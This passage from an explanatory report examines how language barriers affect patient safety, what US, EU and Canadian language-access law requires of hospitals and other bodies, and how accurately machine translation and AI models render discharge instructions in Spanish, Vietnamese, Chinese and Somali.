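The largest of these studies did not find that LEP patients came back more often than English speakers, although frequent misunderstanding of discharge instructions might be expected to have that effect. Derick Jones, an emergency doctor at the Mayo Clinic, and colleagues analysed 745,464 visits to 18 emergency departments in the upper Midwest, as Kusterbeck also reports. LEP patients made 27,906 of the visits. After adjustment, their odds of returning within 72 hours or within seven days were 0.99 times those of English speakers. The intervals around both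 figures rule out an increase of more than about 6%. Somali speakers made nearly 18% of the LEP visits, second only to Spanish speakers, so the result is more relevant than most to a hospital with Somali patients.

Among patients who returned within 72 hours, those with limited English proficiency had odds of admission 1.19 times as high as other patients. The figures fit two explanations. These patients may have waited until they were sicker, or doctors may have been readier to admit someone whose history they couldn't take properly.

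Return visits are also an ambiguous measure of harm. A parent who misreads a dose may never come back or may go to another hospital, and other parents may come back because they understood which warning signs to watch for.

Other studies have found slightly more return visits among these patients. At Mount Sinai hospital in New York, about 5% of patients with limited English proficiency and 4% of English speakers made an unplanned return within three days, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. *Association of limited English proficiency and increased pediatric emergency department revisits* found 28% higher odds of a return that ended in a hospital stay, but the link weakened after adjustment for insurance. Shi's *Language discordance increases risk of hospital readmissions* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis that found higher odds of readmission or an emergency revisit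 when patient and clinician did not share a language. The pooled studies differed considerably in design, and few looked at whether interpreters helped. Overall, patients who do not share a language with their clinicians seem likely to return somewhat more often, but insurance probably accounts for some of the difference, and large health systems can evidently avoid it.

The evidence mostly suggests that hospital death rates do not differ by patients' language. *Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture* (2025) cites a review in which 13 of 16 studies found no link between language and mortality, and the paper also found no link among its own hip fracture patients.

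Longer-term studies have found worse outcomes for patients who do not share a language with their doctor. *Patient–physician language concordance and long-term mortality* (2026) followed 50,375 Canadians through survey and death records. Among people whose home language was neither English, French nor an Indigenous language, those whose regular doctor spoke it had a 27% lower rate of death than those whose doctor did not. For French speakers outside Quebec, the rate was 11% lower, at the edge of statistical significance. *Patient-Physician Language Concordance and Cardiovascular Outcomes Among Patients With Hypertension* (2025) found a similar pattern in people with high blood pressure. Among speakers of other languages, mortality was 28% lower for those whose doctor shared their language. Among French speakers, there were no significant differences in secondary outcomes.

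The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because misunderstandings can do more harm over years of appointments with the same doctor than during a few days in hospital. But conversation alone may not explain the whole 27%. People who find a doctor who speaks their language may also live in larger immigrant communities, with more help from neighbours and relatives, and survey data can only partly adjust for that.

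### What interpreters change

Patients with limited English proficiency (LEP) differ from English speakers in more than language, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of language. Comparing LEP patients who have an interpreter with those who don't comes closer to doing so.

In one such study, researchers taped 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 interpreting errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have affected the child's care. That share was 12% with professional interpreters but 22% with ad hoc interpreters (untrained people such as relatives or staff), which was no better than the 20% with no interpreter. Training mattered more than years of experience. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, 2% of which could have affected care.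 Those with less training made a median of 33, of which 12% could have done so.

*Do Professional Interpreters Improve Clinical Care for Patients with Limited English Proficiency?* (Karliner, Jacobs and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 28 studies, 21 of which looked at professional interpreters separately. It found that professionals improved communication, use of services, clinical outcomes and satisfaction more than ad hoc interpreters did, and brought care close to that of patients without a language barrier. A later review, *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (2023), describes similar benefits for pain treatment, diabetes and stroke care.

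In most of these studies, staff decided when to call an interpreter. They may have done so for the sickest patients or for those with time to wait, which distorts the comparison in ways that are hard to correct. Assigning interpreters at random avoids this problem. *Using professionally trained interpreters to increase patient provider satisfaction* reports a trial with 447 Spanish-speaking emergency patients, in which blocks of time were randomly allocated to in-person professional interpreting or usual care. Satisfaction was nearly four times as high with a professional, but the trial did not measure harm.

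The best evidence on a clinical outcome comes from *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Decreases Readmission Rates* (Karliner, Pérez-Stable and Gregorich, 2017). The study covers a hospital floor that put an interpreter telephone at the bedside of each patient with limited English proficiency in July 2008. The phones had two handsets and a button that connected to a professional interpreter at any hour. Eight months later the hospital remodelled the floor and removed the phones from the bedsides, though many stayed elsewhere on the floor.

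While the phones were at the bedside, interpreter calls rose from 1.7 to 7.9 per LEP patient. The share of LEP patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 17.8% to 13.4%, while among English speakers it rose from 16.7% to 19.7%. The improvement disappeared after the remodelling. Differences in income or insurance do not easily explain this pattern, since LEP patients on the same floor did better only while the phones were there.

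The evidence isn't conclusive, though. English speakers' readmissions rose for unknown reasons, and that rise accounts for about two fifths of the gap that opened between the groups. The benefit also vanished after the remodelling, even though calls stayed at 5.9 per patient, well above the original level. If calls alone had produced the benefit, some of it should have lasted.

The paper's claim about savings is weaker still. It reports 119 avoided readmissions and savings of $161,404 a month. But only 391 of the discharges in those eight months were of LEP patients, so a drop of 4.4 percentage points means about 17 fewer readmissions. At the paper's own cost per stay, that would still save roughly $20,000 a month after paying about $3,500 a month for the calls.

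In *Increased Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Improves Informed Consent*, Lee, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2017) asked Chinese- and Spanish-speaking patients whether they understood the reasons for a procedure and its risks very well, and whether all their questions had been answered. The share who said yes to everything rose from 29% before the hospital installed bedside interpreter phones to 54% after, compared with 74% of English speakers. The phones may not explain the whole improvement, because the share who had a professional interpreter when they signed the consent form rose only from 30% to 40%.

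Bedside interpreter phones hardly changed the discharge conversation. *Hospital discharge preparedness for patients with limited English proficiency* compared 94 patients before the phones arrived with 95 after. More patients knew what their medicines were for (97%, up from 88%), but they felt no better prepared to go home and knew no more about side effects or follow-up appointments. Nurses and doctors said they seldom used the phones at discharge because they preferred an in-person interpreter for complicated cases and spoke to the family in routine ones. Even with a phone by the bed, 43% of patients reported relying on relatives to interpret and 22% reported having no interpreter.

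### When nobody interprets

US law requires hospitals to provide language help, but patients often go without it. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* (2026) cites a study in which 31% of discharge conversations took place without an interpreter. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (2026), a meta-analysis, also found low use and mentions time pressure and limited access among the reasons. Hospitals can increase interpreter use. In *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings* (2025), 95% of the studies reviewed reported an increase on at least one measure.

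Sanchez (2025), in *The Impact of Language Barriers on Patient Safety in Pennsylvania*, reviewed 336 incident reports from 2024 that involved a language barrier. Interpreting was a problem in 277 of them, and in 158 of those the patient had no interpretation because no certified interpreter was available. The most common effect on patients was missed or delayed care, which occurred in 53 of the 95 reports that described an effect. Translated documents came up in only 22 reports, and in 7 of these the translation was wrong or incomplete.

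These numbers, like those from the six-hospital study, cannot be used to calculate a rate. More than 500,000 Pennsylvanians have limited English proficiency, so 336 reports in a year must be a small fraction of the problems that occur. The low count for bad translations is especially hard to interpret, because someone has to notice a translation error before anyone can report it, while a missing interpreter is obvious to everyone in the room.

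Spanish and Nepali appeared most often in the reports. Nepali accounted for 38 of the 158 cases without an available interpreter, and many of these came from two neighbouring counties. A lack of interpreters for a language can therefore be a serious problem for particular hospitals even if few people in the state speak it. An AI system is tempting in this situation because it is available at any hour in languages for which the hospital has no interpreter to call.

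### How much of this applies to AI

In the Ramirez case, a message that mattered for treatment took on a different but plausible meaning, and somebody acted on it before anyone could compare the two versions. The same thing can happen when an AI assistant gives a Somali-speaking parent a fluent sentence with the wrong dose. In one respect the parent at home is worse off than a patient on a ward. A nurse may notice a puzzled face or the wrong syringe, but the assistant receives only the parent's typed messages.

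The doubled odds of harm in the paediatric study do not predict how much harm a chatbot would cause if it made twice as many errors in Yoruba as in English. The families in that study differed from English-speaking families in income and insurance, and some may have faced prejudice or held back out of fear about their immigration status. Better translation would not remove any of that. LEP patients also face a language barrier in every conversation during a stay, from the allergy question to the consent form, while an AI tool may handle only one of those conversations.

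Errors also often do not lead to injury. In the Massachusetts recordings, 18% of the 1,884 errors over 57 visits were potentially harmful, or about six per visit. If most of these had injured the child, harm would be far more common than the 17.7% of hospital stays in the paediatric study, even allowing for the different settings. Errors can be caught when clinicians repeat themselves, parents ask again, or pharmacists query odd doses. In the Seattle study of machine-translated discharge instructions, reviewers found errors serious enough to affect care in 92% of Somali sections, but they graded only the text and did not follow up with families, so the figure does not measure how often patients were harmed.

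None of the hospital outcome studies involved AI, and no study yet seems to have counted injuries among people who used AI in a language where it is less reliable. A hospital could run such a study by introducing its assistant on some wards before others and comparing medication mistakes and return visits among Somali-, Spanish- and English-speaking families, much as the remodelled floor allowed by accident. A precise answer would require data on many more than 26 harmed children, and researchers would have to check for mistakes themselves, because families who misunderstood an instruction are unlikely to report it.

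Whether an assistant does harm or good also depends on what it replaces. Even a flawed assistant might help the 22% of patients who went through discharge without any interpreter, but it would probably be worse for a family that would otherwise have had a trained professional. Hospitals can't assume that staff will use it only for patients who would otherwise have no interpreter. When the bedside interpreter phones moved further away, calls for Chinese-speaking patients fell only from 8.7 to 7.4 per patient, but calls for Spanish-speaking patients fell from 8.5 to 4.3. Karliner and colleagues suspect that staff who knew some Spanish went back to getting by with it. A translation app that every nurse carries would be even easier to fall back on, so a hospital that introduces one should check whether calls to its interpreters drop.

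## What does language-access law require of hospitals, agencies and courts?

US hospitals provide interpreters partly because federal law requires it. The law grew out of a ban on national-origin discrimination and concerns people with limited English proficiency, who numbered about 28.5 million in the US in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The federal government withdrew much of its language-access law in 2025 and 2026, but a regulation covering nearly all of health care remains in effect. A hospital therefore still has clear duties to a Somali-speaking parent, while a city housing office may have few.

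### How language became a civil-rights matter

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. That includes almost every hospital, as well as the state courts, schools and city benefits offices that take federal grants. (Federal courts have a separate statute, the Court Interpreters Act of 1978, which requires interpreters in cases that the US government brings.)

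Title VI bans national-origin discrimination but does not mention language. In 1970, a federal department announced that the ban also protected people with limited English. The Supreme Court agreed in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). San Francisco's schools were teaching about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry in English, which they did not speak, and gave them no extra help. The Court held that giving these pupils the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else was not equal treatment, because they could not follow the lessons. The legal standard of meaningful access builds on that idea and requires that people with limited English proficiency be able to use a service effectively.

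The pupils won without proving that anyone meant to harm them. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact, meaning that a policy that looks neutral hurts one group more than others. A hospital that turns away Somali parents because they are Somali discriminates intentionally, while one that gives every family the same English discharge sheet has a disparate impact, because some families cannot read it.

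*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) made disparate-impact claims much harder to bring. Alabama offered its driving-licence exam only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued. The Supreme Court held that private people can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, which left federal agencies to enforce the rules against disparate impact. It did not decide whether the exam was unlawful. It also assumed, without deciding, that the disparate-impact rules were valid, as the Department of Justice (2025) acknowledges in the preamble to a later regulation. In the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General calls *Lau* "overruled". That slightly overstates what happened, because the Court rejected *Lau*'s reading of the statute but *Sandoval* left the agencies' rules standing.

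After 2001, a parent who could not read a discharge sheet could complain to a federal agency but usually could not sue. Agencies did not do much with their enforcement power. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement of the disparate-impact rules since *Sandoval* as minimal and sporadic. From 2020 to 2024, it had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of every kind, compared with about 5,900 grants and other awards in 2023 alone.

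The distinction between intent and effect matters a great deal for AI, because a language gap is nearly always an effect of a decision and not its purpose. The Supreme Court's test for intent, from a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, is whether officials acted because of the harm to a group and not merely in spite of it. A hospital that picks a cheap model, knowing that it makes more mistakes in Somali, acts in spite of the harm, so Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination would probably not cover its decision.

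Switching the assistant off only in Somali might look more like intentional discrimination. In *Moua v. City of Chico* (2004), a federal court in California rejected a constitutional claim by Hmong crime victims whom the police had not given interpreters, but it added that singling out one language group could suggest hostility toward that group. Other courts have also accepted that language can be a cover for national-origin discrimination. Test results showing dangerous errors in Somali would give a hospital a good explanation other than hostility, but a hospital that had done no testing would find it harder to explain why it had singled out Somali.

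### The four-factor test and the translation thresholds

The "meaningful access" standard does not set the number of interpreters a hospital must hire. In 2002 the Justice Department published guidance with a four-factor test, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees hospitals, adopted much the same test the next year. An organisation had to consider how many people with limited English proficiency it served or was likely to encounter, how often it dealt with them, how important the service was to their lives, and its resources and the cost of the help.

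Suppose the children's hospital serves an area of 400,000 people, including 30,000 Spanish speakers and 1,400 Somali speakers with limited English proficiency. It sends a Spanish-speaking family home several times a day and a Somali-speaking family about once a week. The hospital could justify employing Spanish interpreters and using a telephone service for Somali, but not leaving the Somali family with an English sheet, because a wrong dose is equally dangerous whichever language a family speaks and a large hospital can afford the call. It could more easily justify publishing its newsletter only in English and Spanish.

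The guidance also set population thresholds for written translation. An organisation had strong evidence of compliance if it translated its vital documents for every language group that made up at least 5% of the people it served or numbered at least 1,000, whichever was less. If a group reached 5% but had fewer than 50 members, a written notice in their language of the right to free oral interpretation was enough. These provisions were a safe harbour, meaning that an organisation that didn't follow them had not necessarily violated the law.

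| Language group | Size and share of people served | What the safe harbour called for |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, children's hospital | 30,000 (7.5%) | Translate vital documents |
| Somali, children's hospital | 1,400 (0.35%) | Translate vital documents |
| Nepali, children's hospital | 300 (0.08%) | No written translation, but interpreters where the four factors required them |
| Somali, rural clinic serving 800 people | 45 (5.6%) | A written notice offering free interpretation |

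The Somali group qualifies at the hospital despite its tiny share because the threshold is 1,000 people or 5% of those served, whichever is smaller. For any organisation serving more than 20,000 people, including this hospital with its 400,000, the smaller number is 1,000. Whether a document was vital depended on what might happen if the reader misunderstood it, so instructions for a child's medicines would very likely have counted.

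This scheme was based on the assumption that each extra language costs a lot. With AI, the hospital can add Nepali to its assistant for almost nothing, so it could hardly claim that giving 300 Nepali speakers something in writing was too expensive. But part of the cost has moved to checking whether the Nepali is any good. The thresholds don't help with that, because they were designed to determine which groups should get a translation, on the assumption that a competent translator would write it.

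### What 45 CFR 92.201 requires

Hospitals' language-access duties now come mainly from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. HHS issued the current regulations under it in 2024. They apply to virtually everyone in health care, including hospitals, insurers, nursing homes and state Medicaid agencies (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025, *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*). The main duties to people with limited English proficiency are in section 92.201 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*).

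The hospital must take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access to "each individual" with limited English proficiency who is eligible for its services or likely to be directly affected by them. This duty also covers companions with limited English proficiency. That is essential in a children's hospital, where the patient may be a baby or a ten-year-old who speaks fluent English, and the parent is the one who needs the instructions.

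HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organisations, notes that someone may speak English well enough for some purposes but still have limited proficiency in reading it. A father who chats easily with the nurse may still need the discharge sheet in Somali, and staff may not realise this from his spoken English.

The help must be free, accurate and timely, and it must protect the person's privacy and ability to make independent decisions. The hospital's assistant could write good Somali and still not meet these conditions if it works only through the account of the mother's brother-in-law, because she may not be able to ask about her own child in private.

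The rule requires a hospital to take "reasonable" *steps*, which gives it some freedom in choosing what help to provide. But when the rule requires a particular form of help, that help "must" be accurate, with no exception for rare languages or small budgets. On this reading, a hospital could defend using a telephone interpreter instead of one in the room, but it could not defend a badly wrong Somali translation by showing that good ones are hard to get. HHS might be more lenient in practice, since it judges each case on its facts.

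When a patient or parent needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, meaning someone who has demonstrated skill in both languages, follows professional ethics and can interpret "without changes, omissions, or additions". That phrase is better read as describing the skill an interpreter needs. Almost nobody would qualify if HHS required that result in every conversation, since even the best-trained interpreters in the Massachusetts recordings made errors. HHS also warns that employees who say they speak a language well may not have enough skill to interpret or translate.

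The rule limits whom a hospital can use instead:

- It can't require patients to bring or pay for their own interpreter.
- It can rely on an accompanying adult if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present, the adult agrees, staff record the agreement, and the arrangement is appropriate.
- It can rely on an unqualified adult in an emergency that threatens someone's safety, but only while it finds a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or add to what the adult conveyed.
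- It can rely on a child only in that kind of emergency, and never just because the family asks.
- It can't rely on staff who speak some of the language but are not qualified.

Many hospitals probably break these rules often. In the study of bedside interpreter phones, relatives often interpreted at discharge, and it is unlikely that every patient had first asked for this in private through a professional interpreter. An AI assistant could reduce this reliance on relatives, but the hospital must still offer a human interpreter, because the rules define an interpreter as a person with ethical duties. If a hospital uses machine translation for important or technical text, a qualified human translator must review the result.

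The rule is much more exact about telephone and video lines than about language. Video must be full-motion, without lag or blur, and large enough to show the interpreter's face. But the rule sets no limit on mistakes in a translation and no method for counting them, so a deployer has to work out for itself what "accurate" means in a language such as Somali.

When HHS investigates, it must give substantial weight to the nature and importance of the service and of the particular communication. It must also consider other relevant factors, including how well the organisation's written language-access procedures work. The 2020 regulations used the four-factor test, but the 2024 version dropped it. The number of people who speak a language such as Somali and the cost of serving them are no longer listed, though they may still count as "other relevant factors". The change favours people who speak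 uncommon languages, who tended to come last under the old test.

The hospital must also tell people that free help exists. A separate section of the regulations requires a notice in English and at least the 15 languages that people with limited English proficiency most commonly speak in the state. The notice must accompany discharge papers and consent forms, among other documents. If Nepali came sixteenth in a state, a Nepali-speaking family there could easily receive no notice in their language, even though they would have the same right to an interpreter as everyone else.

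### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that required federal agencies to provide meaningful access. The older order mattered most for services that agencies run themselves, such as Social Security offices, because Title VI covers only organisations that receive federal funds. Agencies may keep their services in other languages, but the new order casts doubt on whether they have to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies*.

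Three weeks later the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance, including the four-factor test. Its *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2025) states that organisations must still obey Title VI and that denying language help can be evidence of national-origin discrimination in some circumstances. The duty therefore remained, but organisations lost the department's explanation of how to meet it. Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance in July 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

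In the Attorney General's memo of July 2025, the Department of Justice encourages federal agencies to consider running programmes only in English where the law allows. It also encourages them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to reach people with limited English, mainly to save money. The memo has no test for what counts as responsible. HHS was more cautious seven months earlier, when it welcomed AI's potential but stressed that humans need to review critical documents.

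The memo also recommends that every translation of essential information carry a note that the English version is authoritative. Lawyers often add such notes, which make sense if two versions conflict in court, but they shift the risk of a translation error onto the reader, who is least able to find it. If a Somali benefits letter gives the wrong appeal deadline, the applicant may be held to the date in the English version, which he can't read.

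The memo is addressed to federal agencies, and the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that it therefore leaves the duties of hospitals and other funding recipients unchanged. That is correct about the parts on English-only services and AI. But the memo also announced that the Justice Department would stop relying on the Title VI disparate-impact rules and directed other agencies to do the same. This affected recipients directly, because they have little reason to follow rules that agencies will not enforce.

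The Department of Justice then removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, the Department of Transportation (2026) did so in June, and HHS followed in July. All three still prohibit intentional discrimination. HHS will consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, so data showing that an assistant served Somali speakers badly could still matter in a case with other signs of hostility.

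The legal argument for the change is fairly strong. *Sandoval* described Title VI as a ban on intentional discrimination only, and the Justice Department reasons that an agency cannot use regulations to forbid what the statute permits. The policy argument fits language help less well. The department objects that disparate-impact rules push organisations to count people by race and adjust their decisions to balance the numbers. But a hospital can provide interpreters without knowing anyone's race, because it only has to ask which language the parent prefers.

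The July change also removed the legal basis for the HHS version of the four-factor test. HHS's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* bases the duty to provide meaningful access on Title VI and one HHS regulation, 45 CFR 80.3(b)(2), which barred methods that have the *effect* of discriminating. HHS has now deleted that rule, as a summary by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, confirms. The four factors are still a sensible way for a hospital to plan, but meeting them, or the old translation thresholds, may not protect it.

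Section 92.201 has so far remained in force. Its text was unchanged on 20 July 2026, and the HHS rule announced three days later amended only the Title VI regulations. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the gender-identity parts of the Section 1557 regulations, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination.

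The HHS language-access rule under Section 1557 could still be vulnerable to legal challenge. Section 1557 borrows the prohibited ground of national origin from Title VI. An opponent could argue that it therefore, like Title VI, prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that HHS had no power to require interpreters from hospitals that do not intend to discriminate. HHS could reply that section 92.201 of the rule sets a direct duty, which doesn't depend on comparing outcomes between groups. A court might accept either argument, so a hospital that plans to use its assistant for several years should not design it around the legal minimum.

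Outside health care, people have already lost more legal protection. Section 1557 doesn't apply to a city benefits office whose chatbot answers questions about housing aid, and Title VI may now protect the office's applicants only from intentional discrimination, depending on which department provides the money. Some other laws help. LeadingAge notes that the Fair Housing Act still recognises disparate impact, and states and cities can have their own language-access laws. But a Somali speaker could still have a federal right to accurate information about a prescription and no clear federal right to the same accuracy about rent assistance, even if one model produced both answers.

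### Sufficient quality in EU criminal cases

European criminal law, by contrast, states what interpretation and translation have to achieve. Directive 2010/64, which binds every EU country except Denmark, gives people suspected or accused of a crime the right to free interpretation and to written translation of essential documents, including the charges, any decision to detain them and any judgment. Both must be good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings, in particular by ensuring that the accused know the case against them and can defend themselves.

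This standard applies to the result, and what it requires depends on the purpose. A translation can be clumsy and still pass if the accused man understands the prosecutor's allegations. If it gives the wrong date for the crime, he may prepare an alibi for the wrong evening, so it can fail however elegant it is. A shortage of interpreters does not excuse the state if the trial was unfair.

The Directive also lets the accused complain about poor interpretation and requires countries to take concrete measures to ensure its quality. In *IS*, a 2021 case, Hungarian police had questioned a Swedish citizen through an interpreter, and nobody could tell how they had chosen the interpreter or whether the interpreter and the suspect had understood each other. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to review the quality of interpretation, and that a court may not try people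 in their absence if poor interpreting kept them from learning what they were accused of. Suspects can seldom judge the interpreting themselves, so a right to complain would help them little if nobody else could check it.

### Equal quality in Canada

Canadian federal institutions must serve the public in English and French, and in *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009) the Supreme Court held that the services must be of equal quality. The case began when French speakers in a rural part of Ontario complained about a federally funded organisation that supported local businesses. Its services in French were so poor that the community had set up its own organisation.

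The Court added that equal quality does not always mean identical services, since what equality requires depends on the nature and purpose of the service. A programme to develop a community's economy, for example, may have to involve French speakers in its design, because translating a plan made for English speakers could miss what French speakers need. By the same reasoning, Somali speakers who rarely read the language might need a voice version of an AI assistant to get as much from it as English speakers get from text.

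The Court also recognised that the duty of linguistic equality does not by itself guarantee a minimum quality of service. The duty covers only English and French, so *DesRochers* does not help a Somali speaker in Toronto unless she also speaks one of those languages.

### What each standard would demand of an AI deployer

None of these standards was written for chatbots, and two of them could not apply to a US hospital. They are still useful models for what a deployer might owe, because applying them to the same system can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the hospital tests its assistant and finds serious errors in 4% of its English answers and 9% of its Somali answers.

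Under "reasonable steps", the main question is what else the hospital could have done. If a stronger model would have cut the Somali errors to 5 for a modest price, it probably should have bought that model. If no available model did better and a translator reviewed the riskiest answers, the hospital might have done enough, even with some errors remaining. The hospital would need records of the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. (The separate requirement in section 92.201 that language help be accurate makes the US rule stricter than this phrase alone.)

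"Sufficient quality" would depend on whether parents can care for their children safely with a system that is wrong 9 times in 100, regardless of its error rate in English or the hospital's effort. Nine errors might be tolerable for questions about visiting hours, but for doses of a strong painkiller even the 4 in English would be too many, and the hospital would have to withdraw or supervise the English version as well. Choosing the maximum number of errors is the hard part. The Directive leaves that choice to judges who know what a fair trial needs, and hospitals would have to make it with clinicians for each task.

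"Equal quality" compares the 4 errors in English with the 9 in Somali. The hospital would fail this standard regardless of how hard it had tried or how harmless the errors were. It could comply by improving the Somali version or, absurdly, by making the English one worse. It would also move further from compliance if a new model cut the English errors from 4 to 1 and left the Somali errors at 9, even though no Somali-speaking parent would be worse off than before.

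## When does a machine translation need a human check?

US health-care regulations require hospitals to check some machine translations, though they set no limit on errors. Under section 92.201(c)(3) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Instructions for a parent on giving a child morphine meet all three conditions, while a notice about the hospital's car park probably meets none.

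### What triggers the duty

The duty to have a human check a machine translation depends mainly on how much harm an error could do, whatever the language or the tool's record. A hospital needs a translator to check a Spanish dosing sheet even if its tool has never made a serious mistake in Spanish, but it can post a Somali parking notice unchecked even if the tool is bad at Somali. The duty also depends on whether the wording is complex or technical, since that makes errors more likely. The language often affects the likelihood of error more, but the rule doesn't take it into account.

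In practice the duty covers most of what a hospital gives to patients. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, an article for the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Nguyen (2026) concludes that many health-care documents are likely to meet at least one of the rule's conditions. The rule does not cover every machine translation, as medical researchers sometimes claim, but the difference hardly matters for discharge instructions.

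OCR, the civil-rights office of HHS, says in the preamble to the 2024 regulations that some commenters asked for a rule covering all machine translation. One pointed to a state health department's website, where Google Translate had translated a statement that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required" as Spanish for "is not necessary". Others replied that the rule left too little room for better technology, and insurers noted that machine translation could save money. OCR chose a compromise because the technology was still evolving but carried "significant potential for error".

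The vaccine example shows why the conditions about stakes are needed. The English sentence is short and plain, so a rule limited to technical text would not have covered it. The Spanish translation is fluent and close to the original, but it turns a statement about the law into what sounds like medical advice.

The rule leaves some room for emergencies. If a paramedic has to treat someone at once and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use a translation app while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. HHS gave this paramedic example in the preamble to its May 2024 regulations, which counts against Nguyen's suggestion that its position varied between then and December, when it described the exception in a letter. The case for skipping the check is much weaker when a family is waiting to go home at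 eight in the evening, since a delay is inconvenient but seldom dangerous.

It is less clear how the rule applies to a chatbot. HHS defines machine translation as automated, text-based translation that gives instant results, and the preamble extends this to speech. A tool that translates the English discharge sheet into Somali clearly qualifies. An assistant that reads the English sheet and writes its own Somali answer to a parent's question may not, because the answer has no English version for a translator to compare it with. A hospital could argue that the assistant has translated nothing, but HHS could reply that a machine is still giving the parent the content of an English document in Somali.

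The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the parent faces the same risk either way. But it would be very hard to comply with, because no translator can approve each reply in a live conversation. Even under the first reading, the hospital's language help would have to be accurate.

Nguyen describes a California bill, AB 1242, that would exclude AI output from the legal definition of a translation unless a human has reviewed it. The bill was pending in the state Senate in May 2026.

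### The Seattle study in detail

The best evidence on the effects of unchecked translation comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos and colleagues took 34 sets of discharge instructions, with a median length of 243 words, that the hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's translation tool each translated all 34 into Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali, and the researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words.

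Two other professional translators per language graded the sections without knowing which version they were reading. The same person graded both versions of a section. They scored each version from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (whether the text was accurate, complete and appropriate), meaning and the severity of any errors. A severity score of 3 or lower counted as "clinically impactful", meaning the error could delay or impair care or harm the patient. When a grader was unsure about the clinical effect, two paediatricians decided.

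| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with such an error: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The researchers also set a non-inferiority margin in advance. To pass, the whole confidence interval for how far the machine's average score fell below the professionals' had to stay under 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In Spanish, the machine passed on adequacy and severity, narrowly missed on meaning, and clearly failed on fluency. On meaning, it was only 0.08 points worse on average, but the interval reached 0.20. In the other three languages, it failed on every measure. The Somali scores were 1.7 to 2.1 points below the professionals'.

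The figures for whole instructions matter more to a family, because a parent takes home the entire sheet. The Spanish result looks less reassuring by this measure, since eight of the 34 machine-translated sheets had a clinically impactful error, compared with four of the professional ones. With so few sheets, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the machine-translated sheets could also be twice as likely to contain such an error.

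The professional translations also had serious errors. In Chinese, 20 of the 34 contained at least one that could affect care. Strict grading may account for some of these, since different people graded each language. For the same reason, the researchers trust comparisons within a language more than comparisons between languages. The graders may also have recognised the machine's style despite the blinding. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as 92% against 13% in Somali.

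The study tested a model built only for translation. The hospital had also tried a general language model from OpenAI, using two sets of instructions per language. Its language staff preferred the translation model's output, and its informatics leaders worried that a general model might invent content. Choosing the translation model was cautious, but the choice rested on very few examples. The study's results are also weak evidence of how well a leading language model of 2026 would translate the same sheets into Somali.

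### Do newer language models change the picture?

Early translation software could be poor even in Spanish. *Accuracy of Computer-Generated, Spanish-Language Medicine Labels* (Sharif and Tse, 2010) found errors in half of the labels it examined from pharmacy software used in the Bronx. Google Translate was much better by 2019. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) reports that it mistranslated 8% of a set of emergency-department instructions in Spanish and 19% in Chinese. The paper's own test found accuracy of 94% in Spanish but only 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian.

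Machine translation into Spanish now seems to need little correction. Carreras Tartak and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to translate 100 sets of free-text notes that emergency doctors had written for their patients. Two doctors and two certified interpreters gave the translations average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. Only one translation received a 3, which the researchers had defined as substandard. The reviewer had objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the team then accepted it as one of several correct terms. The study had no professional translations for comparison, and finding no serious errors in 100 sets of notes is still compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to about 3%. Even so, the result is better than the Seattle tool's in Spanish.

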